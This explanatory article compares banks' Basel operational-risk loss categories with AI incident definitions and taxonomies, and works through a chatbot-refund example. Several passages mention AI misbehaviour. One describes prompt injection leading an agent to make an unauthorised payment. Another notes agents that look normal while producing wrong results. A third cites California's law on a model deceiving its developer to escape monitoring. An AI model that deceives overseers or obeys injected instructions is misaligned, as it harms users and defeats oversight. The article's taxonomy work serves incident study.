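# AI incident and harm taxonomies: lessons from banks' operational risk data

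## Operational losses in banks and incidents involving AI

A taxonomy of AI incidents is a scheme for sorting events in which AI has caused harm, or nearly caused it, so that people can count and compare them. Most such schemes are only a few years old. Banks have used a similar scheme since the early 2000s for operational losses, which is money they lose through fraud, mistakes, misconduct and broken systems. Bank supervisors set rules for recording these losses.

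### Operational risk and the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets), part of the international rulebook for bank capital, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation. For example, a bank has an operational loss if a clerk sends a loan to the wrong person and the money never comes back, whereas a loss on a loan that the borrower cannot repay is a credit loss.

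The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors. The Group of Ten's central bank governors set it up at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt and other disturbances in currency and banking markets. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to its own history. Its charter commits members to applying its standards in their own jurisdictions.

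The best known of these standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and can absorb losses before depositors suffer. The first accord, in 1988, set minimum capital at 8% of risk-weighted assets and dealt with credit risk. A 1996 amendment added market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions. The second accord, Basel II, added operational risk in 2004. In *PRIMER*, the regulation specialist Gulija traces supervisors' interest in operational risk to several events of the 1990s, including the 1995 collapse of the London bank Barings, caused by one trader's hidden losses. Banking products and technology were also growing more complex.

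The Committee wanted loss data because a capital requirement has to be a number. Under the current method, a bank starts with a figure from its financial statements that approximates the operational risk from its size and activities. A multiplier then raises or lowers the requirement according to the bank's average annual losses over the previous ten years, so a bank with large losses for its size must hold more capital. However, the smallest banks normally don't apply this adjustment, and national supervisors may remove it for every bank in their jurisdiction.

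### The seven event types

The capital formula uses a bank's total losses, regardless of type. Classifying losses by type serves risk management and supervision. A supervisor may ask a bank to map its loss history onto seven categories, called Level 1 event types in the rulebook. Each is divided into Level 2 categories, which are illustrated with typical activities.

| Event type | Where the loss comes from | Everyday example |
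|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves at least one insider | A cashier steals from the till |
| External fraud | Fraud or theft by outsiders | A thief forges a customer's signature on a cheque |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law; injury claims; discrimination | An employee slips on a wet floor and claims compensation |
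| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failure to meet a duty to clients, or the design of a product | An adviser sells a retired couple an unsuitable investment |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters and other damage to property | A flood wrecks a branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | A software fault stops card payments for a day |
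| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions, or trouble with trading partners and suppliers | A clerk types an extra zero into a payment |

The Committee settled the list while consulting widely with banks, and it has hardly changed since. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification*, an annex from the 2003 draft of Basel II, has the same seven types with almost the same definitions. Both versions include check kiting, a fraud that exploits the delay before cheques clear, but neither has an entry for AI. A bank could classify a loss from a faulty algorithm as "model errors" under clients, products and business practices, "model / system misoperation" under execution, delivery and process management, or "software" under system failures.

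### What counts as an AI incident

There is no equivalent of the Basel definition for AI, and two of the most widely used wordings differ on a basic point.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection built from submitted and published reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because the database records what public sources report, and its editors do not rule on every factual claim. To judge whether AI played a large enough part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The AI system need not be the only or main cause, and deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction.

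The guide defines near harm fairly strictly. The system must have helped create a chain of events that could easily have led to harm, and something outside the system must have interrupted that chain. A robot moving dangerously counts as near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on usually does not count either.

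*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2024, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms covered are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, harm to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is called an "AI hazard".

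An example from the AIID guide shows how its definitions differ from the OECD's. A victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to transfer money when a bank employee steps in. The AIID counts this as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it looks more like a hazard, because the money never moved. The OECD's hazards are also broader than the AIID's near harms, because they include circumstances that could lead to harm, which the AIID would usually classify as an "issue".

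Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split across the field. Most policy definitions require realised harm, including the European Union's definition of the serious incidents that companies must report, while broader definitions also cover potential harm. A bank's loss event is closer to what the OECD calls an incident, because it must have cost the bank money.

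### The public collections

Much other work builds on the AIID. Its incident numbers had reached 1697 by September 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), and Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incidents between May and July in *AI Incident Roundup*. In one recent entry, an AI note-taking tool reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. In another, a Californian police officer reportedly used a network of licence-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing.

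The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find events in the world's news every day. In early December 2026 the OECD's site showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. That is more than ten times the AIID's total, but the two totals are not directly comparable, because the monitor includes hazards and finds events automatically, whereas AIID editors write up each incident from reports.

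The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The Basel definition of operational risk excludes reputational risk. The repository is now a public resource with more than 2,200 incidents collected from the media, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026). It also covers algorithms and automation that some people might not consider AI.

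The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify incidents from the AIID and collects no reports of its own. It has classified 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the five taxonomies applied to each incident, which cover the severity of the harm, its cause, the risk domain, the risk subdomain, and the risk tier under the EU's AI Act.

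Banks classify operational losses with a single list, whereas one set of AI incident records has five taxonomies. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* cites a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk, though many of those classify possible future dangers and were not designed to sort past events. The AIID hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

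### Where the two fields resemble each other

Most operational losses are small and a few are enormous. Gulija gives this as a main difference between operational risk and a bank's other major risks. Research reviewed in *How to spot outliers* (2026) found that extreme losses are "heavy-tailed", meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. Averages can therefore mislead. If a bank loses €10 million a year for nine years and €1 billion in the tenth, its average annual loss is €109 million, which is far from the actual loss in any of those years.

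Harm from AI may well be heavy-tailed too, but the evidence is thinner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give heavy tails, sparse data and rapid change as reasons to keep updating models of AI risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems will eventually produce severe accidents. These are good reasons to expect a heavy tail, but they are not measurements of one, and AI databases have no common unit, such as money, in which to measure it.

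People in banks and AI companies who know about failures often have reasons not to disclose them. Where the loss multiplier applies, a bank that records more losses can end up with a higher capital requirement. But the rules also discourage under-recording, because a bank whose data fall short of the standards cannot use a good loss record to lower its requirement, and its supervisor may raise it. An AI developer that publicises a failure risks bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, and in most cases no supervisor checks what it left out. *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, by the IT services company HCLTech, found no explicit reference to an AI incident in listed companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This may be partly because few incidents were big enough to require disclosure.

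*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public AI incident databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), notes that an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible but wrong results.

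Under Basel's rules, loss data are also most relevant when they relate to a bank's current business and technology. This condition is harder for AI incident data to meet because AI changes so quickly. A ten-year record of AI incidents would now reach back to 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Categories can become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on technical methods and designed before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under that taxonomy's "other" category.

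### Who bears the harm

The biggest difference is whose losses are counted. A bank's loss data covers the bank's own costs, and the Basel Committee's examples are fines, penalties, settlements and the replacement of damaged assets. Harm to customers appears only if the bank pays for it. If a bank sells a thousand people the wrong pension and compensates six hundred, its loss data will include the cost of compensating the six hundred but not the losses of the other four hundred.

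AI harms mostly fall on people other than the company that built or used the system. The Australian patient had to deal with a false drug claim in a medical record, while the maker of the note-taking tool may have lost nothing. The AIID has separate fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party largely for this reason. Banks therefore have a source of evidence that AI companies lack, though this is an inference from the two sets of definitions and not a published finding. Money that leaves a bank shows up in its accounts, even if someone later files it under the wrong heading, whereas an AI company keeps no comparable record of harm to people outside it.

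The size of AI incidents is also harder to compare. A bank can add the loss from a robbery to the loss from a software failure because it measures both losses in euros. An AI incident database covers harms as different as deaths, wrongful arrests and faked photographs, and putting them on a common scale requires a judgement about how much each one matters. The records also differ in how they are checked, since Basel requires regular independent audits of a bank's loss data, while many AIID entries are based on allegations in the press.

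### Published comparisons

As of December 2026, no published study seems to compare the seven Basel event types directly with AI incident taxonomies. The closest work covers only one or the other.

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes that financial regulators, rather than volunteers, should report AI incidents in capital markets. The proposal draws more on how banks are supervised than on their operational risk categories. Its trial used synthetic data to show how such reports might help monitor systemic risk and detect market manipulation, so it provides little evidence on whether real incidents would be reported.

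The consultancy Oxford Economics, working with HCLTech, drafted a template for the US financial sector with five types of AI incident: operational failures, decision-support errors, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and compliance and privacy failures. An operational risk manager would recognise most of them. Deloitte instead fitted AI into a taxonomy that banks already use, the reference taxonomy of the Operational Risk eXchange (ORX). Its exercise covers how AI might affect a bank's own exposures, but not harm outside the bank.

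Insurers have a more practical interest, because they cannot price a risk without loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls on them to agree on a data structure and taxonomy for AI incidents, but leaves the taxonomy to a future paper. Touzet and colleagues draw lessons from finance, as well as from nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity and submarines. They study how to model harms that have not yet happened, and discuss classifying past events only as one input to the models.

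## Causes, events and effects

A bank can classify a loss by its cause, the event or its effects. Suppose a clerk at the end of a double shift sends a payment to the wrong account, and the recipient spends the money. The long shift is a cause, the misdirected payment is the event, and the money the bank has to write off is an effect. *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk* (Moosa, 2007) describes these three ways of classifying losses and warns that the causal relations between causes, events and effects are complex and indeterminate.

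A list that mixes causes, events and effects gives unreliable counts. Suppose a bank's list contains "software fault", "wrong payment" and "customer compensation", and the bank makes ten wrong payments in a year. Software faults caused six of them, and seven led to compensation. If staff file each case under every heading that fits, the bank has 23 entries for ten cases. If they pick one heading per case, the totals depend on which headings they tend to choose, and a fall in recorded wrong payments may only mean that staff have started filing them as software faults.

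### Where each appears in the Basel rules

The Basel definition of operational risk lists people, processes, systems and external events as causes. Basel's seven event types describe what happened, such as a theft or a failed transaction. Moosa points out that the link between causes and event types isn't straightforward. For example, an employee's theft counts as internal fraud, but its causes might include a dishonest employee (people), a missing second signature (processes) and a broken alarm (systems).

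The Basel Committee's *QIS 2* (2001) listed six effects on a bank's profit and loss separately from the seven event types. In May 2001 the Committee used this survey to ask banks for three years of data on individual losses, to help it set the new capital charge.

| Loss effect | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write-downs | Assets lose value through theft, fraud, unauthorised activity, or market and credit losses that an operational event brings about | A trader's unauthorised bets lose money |
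| Loss of recourse | A third party doesn't meet its obligations, and the bank's own mistake is to blame for the loss | Faulty documents stop the bank enforcing a contract |
| Restitution | Payments to third parties for operational losses for which the bank is legally responsible | The bank misprices a trade and compensates the client |
| Legal liability | Judgments, settlements and other legal costs | The bank pays outside lawyers to defend a claim |
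| Regulatory and compliance | Fines and other penalties | A supervisor fines the bank |
| Loss of or damage to assets | Physical assets lose value through an accident | A fire destroys office equipment |

The survey defined an event as any occurrence on the event list that leads to one or more of these effects. A bank added up an event's effects to find the size of the loss. The Committee's example was a computer fault that interrupts trading while the market moves against the bank. The loss includes the cost of closing the position, payments to clients, a consultant's fee and overtime, but not any new hardware the bank decides to buy afterwards. Banks didn't have to submit the breakdown by effect. The Committee offered it as a worksheet to keep loss figures in line with the banks' accounts.

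### The case for counting events

Categories add up to a total only if each case falls into exactly one of them. Sorting by cause doesn't ensure this because an event often has more than one cause. Neither does sorting by effect, since one misdirected payment may lead to a write-off, a lawyer's bill and a fine. Effects also take time to appear, so banks in the 2001 survey were told to record all later effects under the date they discovered the event.

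An event is usually easier to identify than its cause or effects. A bank can see that a payment went to the wrong account before it knows why, or what the mistake will cost. Moosa similarly notes that an event is where losses materialise, which makes a risk manager's job easier. On this argument, the bank should count events and record the causes and effects as details of each one.

*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* (Politano, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents in financial firms. It assigns each incident one primary event, as many causes as apply, and every material impact. Under this scheme, prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into text that an AI system reads, is a cause. The unauthorised payment that follows is the event, and it would be classified the same way if misuse of one of the agent's tools had caused it. Politano also gives a practical reason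 for the split: engineers and security staff can take responsibility for causes, and business managers for events. The article works through two invented cases but doesn't test the scheme on real incidents.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that every occurrence has one natural description. Politano has to separate "unauthorized execution" from "autonomous policy violation", and does so by asking whether an outside attacker manipulated the agent, which is a question about cause. The 2001 survey's decision tree is similar. Once a loss qualifies, the first question is whether anyone intended to defraud the bank or break the rules, and the second is whether a member of staff was involved. A case that fits two event types goes to whichever comes first in the tree. The categories are mutually exclusive because the Committee put the questions in a fixed order, and a different order would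 produce different counts.

### Objections to the event categories

Moosa reports that Peccia proposed a rival scheme in 2003. Peccia thought that the usual sorting of causes into system problems and poor controls was prone to misclassification and double counting, and that people still commonly confused causes with effects. Peccia preferred to sort losses by their area of impact on a bank's results, because the ultimate aim was to explain why earnings fluctuate.

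Peccia's complaint about causes supports event categories as much as effect categories. Sorting by effect does have one advantage, because the amounts can be added together. If a bank splits a €100,000 loss into €70,000 of restitution and €30,000 of legal costs, the parts still add up to the total, even though one event now appears under two headings. But a bank that knows only that it paid €50 million in restitution can't tell whether to retrain its salespeople or replace its software. Moosa notes that managers who want to reduce losses need to know the causes, because those are what they can act on. Adding up effects also works less well for AI incidents, because their harms have no common unit.

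Another objection is that some of the event types aren't purely events. The survey describes the event type "damage to physical assets" in almost the same terms as "loss of or damage to assets", which is one of the six effects. The event type "system failures" overlaps with "systems", one of the causes in the definition. Examples further down the list include "miscommunication", "software" and "model errors", which explain a loss more than they describe it. If a software fault sends out a batch of wrong payments, a bank could plausibly file the loss under system failures or under execution, so its total for system failures depends partly on how often staff chose to file by cause.

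A list of causes alone has the same problem. Moosa gives one with four headings: people, process, technology and external risk. It puts employee error under process rather than people, and hacking under technology, although many hackers are outsiders.

### Why the 2025 European taxonomy leaves causes out

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks in the European Union, considered adding causes when it revised the event categories but decided against it. The EBA's *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) argues briefly that the revised categories and the new flags already provide a lot of detail about each event, which banks and supervisors can use to identify the main causes. The EBA did not argue that causes are unreliable or too hard to establish.

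The flags restore some information about causes. The EBA says their main purpose is to identify events with common risk characteristics or causes, and a single loss may have several flags. For example, the EBA dropped a proposed category for cyber losses because these could fall under several event types, and created a flag for cyber-attacks instead.

However, flags record causes only coarsely. A supervisor can see from a model risk flag that a model contributed to the loss, but not whether the trouble was old data, a skipped test or an ignored warning. A bank that wants to prevent the next loss still needs to record this detail somewhere. The industry body ORX publishes a cause and impact taxonomy alongside its event types, and it found that banks' own lists of causes are often based on the four in the Basel definition.

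### AI taxonomies on the same three axes

Sidhu and colleagues divide AI incident taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify what harm it caused. In banking terms, these are causes and effects, and the division leaves out events. The three entries in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* all fit this pattern to some degree.

**Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** is mainly a taxonomy of technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents it as a way to classify incidents from public reports, which seldom reveal exactly what went wrong inside a system. An annotator starts with the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always known. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer the technology involved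 and the likely technical failures, and marks each label "known" or "potential".

In a first batch of 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were only "potential". The average incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 technical failure causes. That makes about 155 causes for 41 incidents, so a tally of causes shows which faults come up often but not how many incidents there were. The method may also be somewhat circular, because annotators infer causes partly from the labels on earlier incidents, and an early mistake could spread to later ones.

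**The CSET framework**, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies effects. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, divide harm into tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible harm, such as psychological harm or a damaged reputation. They separate the two because people agree more readily on whether tangible harm has occurred. One incident can involve several harms. In their Dutch example, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, disproportionately immigrant ones, and put many of them into debt.

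The word "event" can mislead a reader who comes to this framework from banking. A "harm event" is harm that definitely occurred, and a "harm issue" is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. The terms record whether there was an effect, not what kind of thing happened.

**The MIT taxonomies** cover both causes and effects. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from existing frameworks and sorted them in two ways. Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment, with an "other" option in each case. Their domain taxonomy, which they present as a classification by effects, has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

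The causal taxonomy suits risks better than incidents. A system usually has to be in use before it can harm anyone, and according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only 2% of the incidents reported to the AIID count as pre-deployment. The question about intent is more informative, and about half of the incidents were classified as intentional.

The domain taxonomy mixes causes with effects, a problem similar to Basel's. Slattery and colleagues describe it as a catalogue of "hazards and harms", and a hazard is closer to a cause than to an effect. Discrimination is an effect, but "malicious actors & misuse" is about who did something and why, and the domain for system failures and limitations is about what was wrong with the technology.

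The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. These figures can't show whether AI systems became more reliable, though they may well have. Shares have to add up to 100%, so a surge in scams pushes the others down. The tracker also allows only one domain per incident, so a case where a weak model misinforms somebody has to go under either misinformation or system failures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested scoring how relevant every category is to an incident, which would ease the second problem.

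### Does any AI taxonomy classify events?

A Basel event type is meant to give each incident a single category for what happened. None of these three schemes does this, though some others come closer.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm, drawing on more than 200 incidents and then checking the list against a random sample of 200. Harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems are intentional. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting. Basel's decision tree also separates deliberate acts from accidents early on. But Hoffmann's mechanisms explain how harm came about, and several can operate at once, as when somebody attacks a system in order to misuse it, so counts by mechanism, like counts by cause, can add up to more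 than the number of incidents.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) is probably the closest match to a bank's loss record. It analyses 202 privacy and ethical incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, using 13 incident types grouped by stage of the AI lifecycle. It records causes, responsible entities, sources of disclosure and impacts separately, much as a bank's loss record does. Its scope is narrower, though, because it leaves out incidents that raise no privacy or ethical concern. It also includes some cases where harm was only a risk.

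Legal definitions depend heavily on effects. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does name some events, according to Sidhu and colleagues. It lists theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model, but these count only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

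### A chatbot and a refund

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that she can get a €900 loan fee back if she cancels within 30 days. The bank has no such policy. She cancels, the bank refuses the refund, and while she argues she misses a rent payment and her landlord charges her €50. The bank eventually refunds the €900 and pays a lawyer €600. It finds that the chatbot had used an old web page, that nothing checked its answers against the current policy, and that a manager had skipped the usual tests.

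| Scheme | Where the case goes | What a count would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF (causes) | Technical faults: the old source text and the missing check | Which technical faults recur | The number of cases, and the manager's decision |
| MIT causal (causes) | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | How many incidents are accidents | Which fault to fix |
| Basel event types (events) | Clients, products and business practices | How often the bank fails its clients | The chatbot |
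| CSET (effects) | Tangible harm: financial loss | How often people lose money | How they lost it |
| MIT domain (mixed) | Misinformation | How often AI misinforms people | Whether anybody lost money |
| Six loss effects (effects) | Restitution, €900; legal liability, €600 | What such mistakes cost the bank | The customer's €50 |

Several of these entries require judgement. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, someone who gave more weight to the skipped tests might choose "human" as the cause, or "other" because people and software both contributed. Slattery and colleagues assigned 21% of their coded risks to "other", which covers unclear cases as well as joint ones.

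Basel's decision tree rules out fraud, workplace injury and damaged property. It also rules out a system failure, because the chatbot was running normally when it gave the wrong answer. That leaves either a negligent failure in the bank's duty to a client or a routine error in documents, account management or processing. The first seems to fit better, but a bank that chose the second would file the loss under execution. In Politano's scheme the event would be "incorrect customer guidance", which is more specific than either.

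If the customer had given up when the bank first refused, the bank would have had no loss event to classify, but her lost €900 would still be a harm event under CSET's framework.

If a clerk gave another customer the same wrong answer by phone, with the same result, the bank's loss data would show two failures towards clients and nothing to distinguish them. If an outside technology firm had supplied the chatbot, the EBA's rules would add flags for technology risk and third-party risk, but the EBA has no flag for AI. The AIID would include the chatbot's mistake, if somebody reported it, but not the clerk's, so it couldn't show whether chatbots mislead customers more often than clerks do. That comparison would require an event category that covers both cases and a flag for AI involvement.

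## How the seven Basel categories were drawn up and disputed

The seven event types grew out of a plan for a formula. In January 2001 the Basel Committee, in *Operational Risk* (2001), proposed that banks with good enough records should work out their capital from their own losses. A bank would divide its activities into business lines, such as retail banking or asset management, and divide the losses in each line into types. Each pairing of a business line with a loss type formed a cell, and each cell needed its own calculation:

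capital for one cell = γ × EI × PE × LGE

EI is the exposure indicator, a measure of how much business the bank does. PE is the probability of a loss event, and LGE is the share of the exposed amount that the bank loses when an event happens. The product of these three is the expected loss. Supervisors would set gamma (γ), which scales the expected loss up to allow for unusually bad periods.

Suppose a bank makes a million payments of €1,000 each, so EI is €1 billion. Ten payments go astray, which makes PE 1 in 100,000, and the bank loses half the money each time, so LGE is 50%. The expected loss is €5,000. If gamma were 10, the bank would hold €50,000 of capital for that cell. It would then add up the capital for all the cells.

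For this sum to work, every loss had to go into exactly one cell. Otherwise the bank's capital requirement would count some losses twice or leave them out. The Committee therefore asked for "non-overlapping and comprehensive" loss types. It also wanted few enough of them to keep the scheme simple.

### Who wrote the list

Banks did much of the drafting alongside the Risk Management Group, the Basel Committee's working group on operational risk. The Committee thanked the European Banking Federation, the Institute of International Finance, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association and a technical working group of ten international banks. It took its business lines from a scheme the industry had already devised for collecting loss data. It also relied on an industry working group to define the grid of loss events, according to *Basel Committee Proposals for Operational Risk*, a set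 of slides from the Federal Reserve Board (Cole, 2001).

The January loss types were effects, such as write-downs and payments to third parties. The Committee considered the measurement of causes too undeveloped to use, and it expected its loss types to last. Four months later, it had moved the effects to an optional worksheet and put seven event types in the main grid. It had also added an eighth business line, agency services, which includes looking after securities for clients, so the grid had 56 cells (eight business lines by seven event types).

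The instructions for the May 2001 survey mention 21 Level 2 categories, but the Basel Committee listed only 20 in the annex. Six come under execution, five under clients, products and business practices, and just one each under physical damage and system failures. The next survey, described in the Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Data Collection Exercise* (2002), used 20. The same 20 appear in the Federal Reserve's copy of the 2003 draft and in the Committee's final Basel II text of June 2004. The Committee dropped none of the categories it originally listed, so "21" was probably a miscount. In the European Union, the EBA has since kept the seven event types but written 26 new Level 2 categories under them, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025).

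### Mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive

The Committee wanted what is usually called a "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" set of categories, meaning that no case fits two categories and every case fits at least one. A railway that sorts its passengers into under 18, 18 to 64, and 65 or over meets both conditions. Sorting them into children, students and pensioners meets neither, because a 16-year-old student fits two categories and a 40-year-old plumber fits none.

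The decision tree's questions came in a fixed order, so each event was assigned only one event type, but it could fall under several business lines. If an event caused losses in several lines, the bank split the loss between them and repeated the same reference number in each. A single event could therefore appear in several rows of the grid but only one column.

The Committee made its list exhaustive partly by defining an operational risk event as an occurrence on the list. That definition doesn't help a bank classify a loss that nobody on the working group had imagined, and the seven event types don't include "other".

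However, the lower levels contain small residual categories. One of the examples under execution is "other task misperformance", and the only Level 2 category for physical damage is "disasters and other events". The decision tree also seems to send a case to execution when the answer to every other question is no. If so, execution is an unlabelled "other", and a high count there may partly reflect losses that didn't fit the other categories.

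The survey instructions don't explain why they leave out a residual type. The reason may be that each cell in the formula needed a sensible measure of exposure, and a miscellaneous category has no obvious one. In the draft formulas of May 2001, the Basel Committee related physical damage to the book value of a bank's property, and workplace losses partly to its number of employees. For the other five types it used measures such as deals, trades or accounts.

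### The promised review

The Basel Committee told banks in May 2001 that it would study their Level 2 data and consider merging or splitting the seven event types. There is no published sign that it did.

The Basel Committee published the results in January 2002 in *The Quantitative Impact Study for Operational Risk*, which ends with a list of lessons for future surveys. The Committee promised to re-examine the definitions of the business lines but proposed no change to the event types. It then announced several changes for the 2002 survey, such as dropping the question about loss effects and adding one about expected recoveries, but again did not change the event types. The Risk Management Group mentioned some internal analysis of how losses vary, so it may have reviewed the categories privately and decided to keep them. Outsiders couldn't review the categories themselves, because the published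 results stop at Level 1.

The Committee also had less reason to adjust the categories by then. Its September 2001 working paper, *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk*, had replaced the cell-by-cell formula with "advanced measurement approaches", which let banks build their own models, so supervisors no longer had to find a gamma for each of 56 cells. Banks had meanwhile begun to organise their records around the seven types, and any change would have made old and new figures harder to compare. This probably helped the list survive, though no source gives it as a reason.

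### Could banks measure operational risk at all?

The loudest dispute was over the capital charge rather than the categories. Goodhart (2001), in *Operational Risk*, called operational risk "extremely hard to define". American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk* reported that many bankers went further and argued that nobody could measure it accurately enough to set capital.

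Supervisors had started from the assumption that operational risk accounted for about 20% of a bank's required capital. First Union, a bank in North Carolina, objected that by its calculation this would require it to hold $3.2 billion, four to five times what it was setting aside for such risks, according to American Banker's *Making Basel Better*. It suspected that some banks had confused the Committee by including "business risk", such as the danger of a poor business model, in the figures they supplied. If First Union was right, the trouble began when banks put two kinds of risk under one heading before anyone had agreed what the heading meant.

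The Committee's own evidence gave the critics some support. In its surveys of 2000, most banks were at an early stage of measuring operational risk, and many tracked no warning indicators. A few had tested whether their indicators moved with actual losses, but the results were inconclusive. The Financial Guardian Group, a lobby that opposed the charge, later quoted to the Committee the Risk Management Group's own warnings about its data. *Response to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Consultation Paper (CP3)* (Thirlwell, 2003) also described unresolved problems of policy and implementation, even though Thirlwell had founded a loss database shared by some 30 international banks.

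The critics had good reason to doubt precise capital figures, but their argument has less force against sorting past losses into types, which doesn't require a forecast. The 30 banks in the first survey reported 27,371 losses worth €2.6 billion, so they could clearly count and value at least some of what had gone wrong. But only 39 of those losses exceeded €10 million, and these made up 45% of the total value. A handful more or fewer would have changed the results considerably, and three years of data would catch few of the rarest disasters. Many of the banks also said their records were incomplete.

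### Business lines that didn't match the banks

The business lines were a problem because banks organise themselves differently. In January 2001 the Basel Committee put private banking, which serves wealthy individuals, under retail banking, but asked in a footnote whether some of it belonged under asset management. It also hadn't decided whether to include insurance.

Losses in shared departments were even harder to assign to a business line. If a bank's central computer centre fails, every business line may suffer, and the bank has to divide the loss using its internal accounting rules. Two banks with the same failure could therefore report it differently. After the first survey, the Basel Committee said it might offer more guidance on central operations and on profit centres that fit no single line. In the 2002 survey, it asked banks to identify losses from their corporate centre. Complaints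 about business lines thus led to a change within a year, while the event types stayed as they were. One likely reason is that theft means the same thing in every bank, whereas the meaning of "commercial banking" depends on how a particular bank is organised.

### Do the event types hold unlike losses?

With only seven categories, some have to combine very different events. Execution, for example, covers both typing errors and disputes with suppliers. The Committee evidently saw this risk, since it had offered to split any category that proved too mixed. The first survey's results allow a partial test of whether any were.

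| Event type | Events | Share of events | Share of value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 745 | 2.7% | 10.7% | €375,000 |
| External fraud | 9,961 | 36.4% | 20.3% | €53,000 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 741 | 2.7% | 2.9% | €103,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 1,749 | 6.4% | 27.5% | €412,000 |
| Damage to physical assets | 1,225 | 4.5% | 3.0% | €65,000 |
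| Business disruption and system failures | 1,456 | 5.3% | 0.8% | €15,000 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 11,494 | 42.0% | 34.8% | €79,000 |

The types do separate losses of different sizes. A typical bank had many clerical errors and cases of outside fraud. Disputes over how it had treated its clients were far less common but costlier.

Losses of the same type also differ widely between business lines. The average external fraud cost €27,000 in retail banking and €244,000 in commercial banking, which lends to companies. Some banks had reported very small losses and others hadn't, so a fairer comparison leaves out everything under €10,000. The averages are then €54,000 and €554,000, still a tenfold gap. For execution errors, the same cutoff shrinks the gap between retail banking and the trading business from tenfold to about fourfold.

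This doesn't prove that the Committee should have split external fraud. A forged signature on a company loan costs more than one on a personal cheque, but the method is the same and the remedy may be too. A stronger test would be whether types of fraud such as forgery and hacking produced different patterns of loss. The Committee collected data at that level but didn't publish it.

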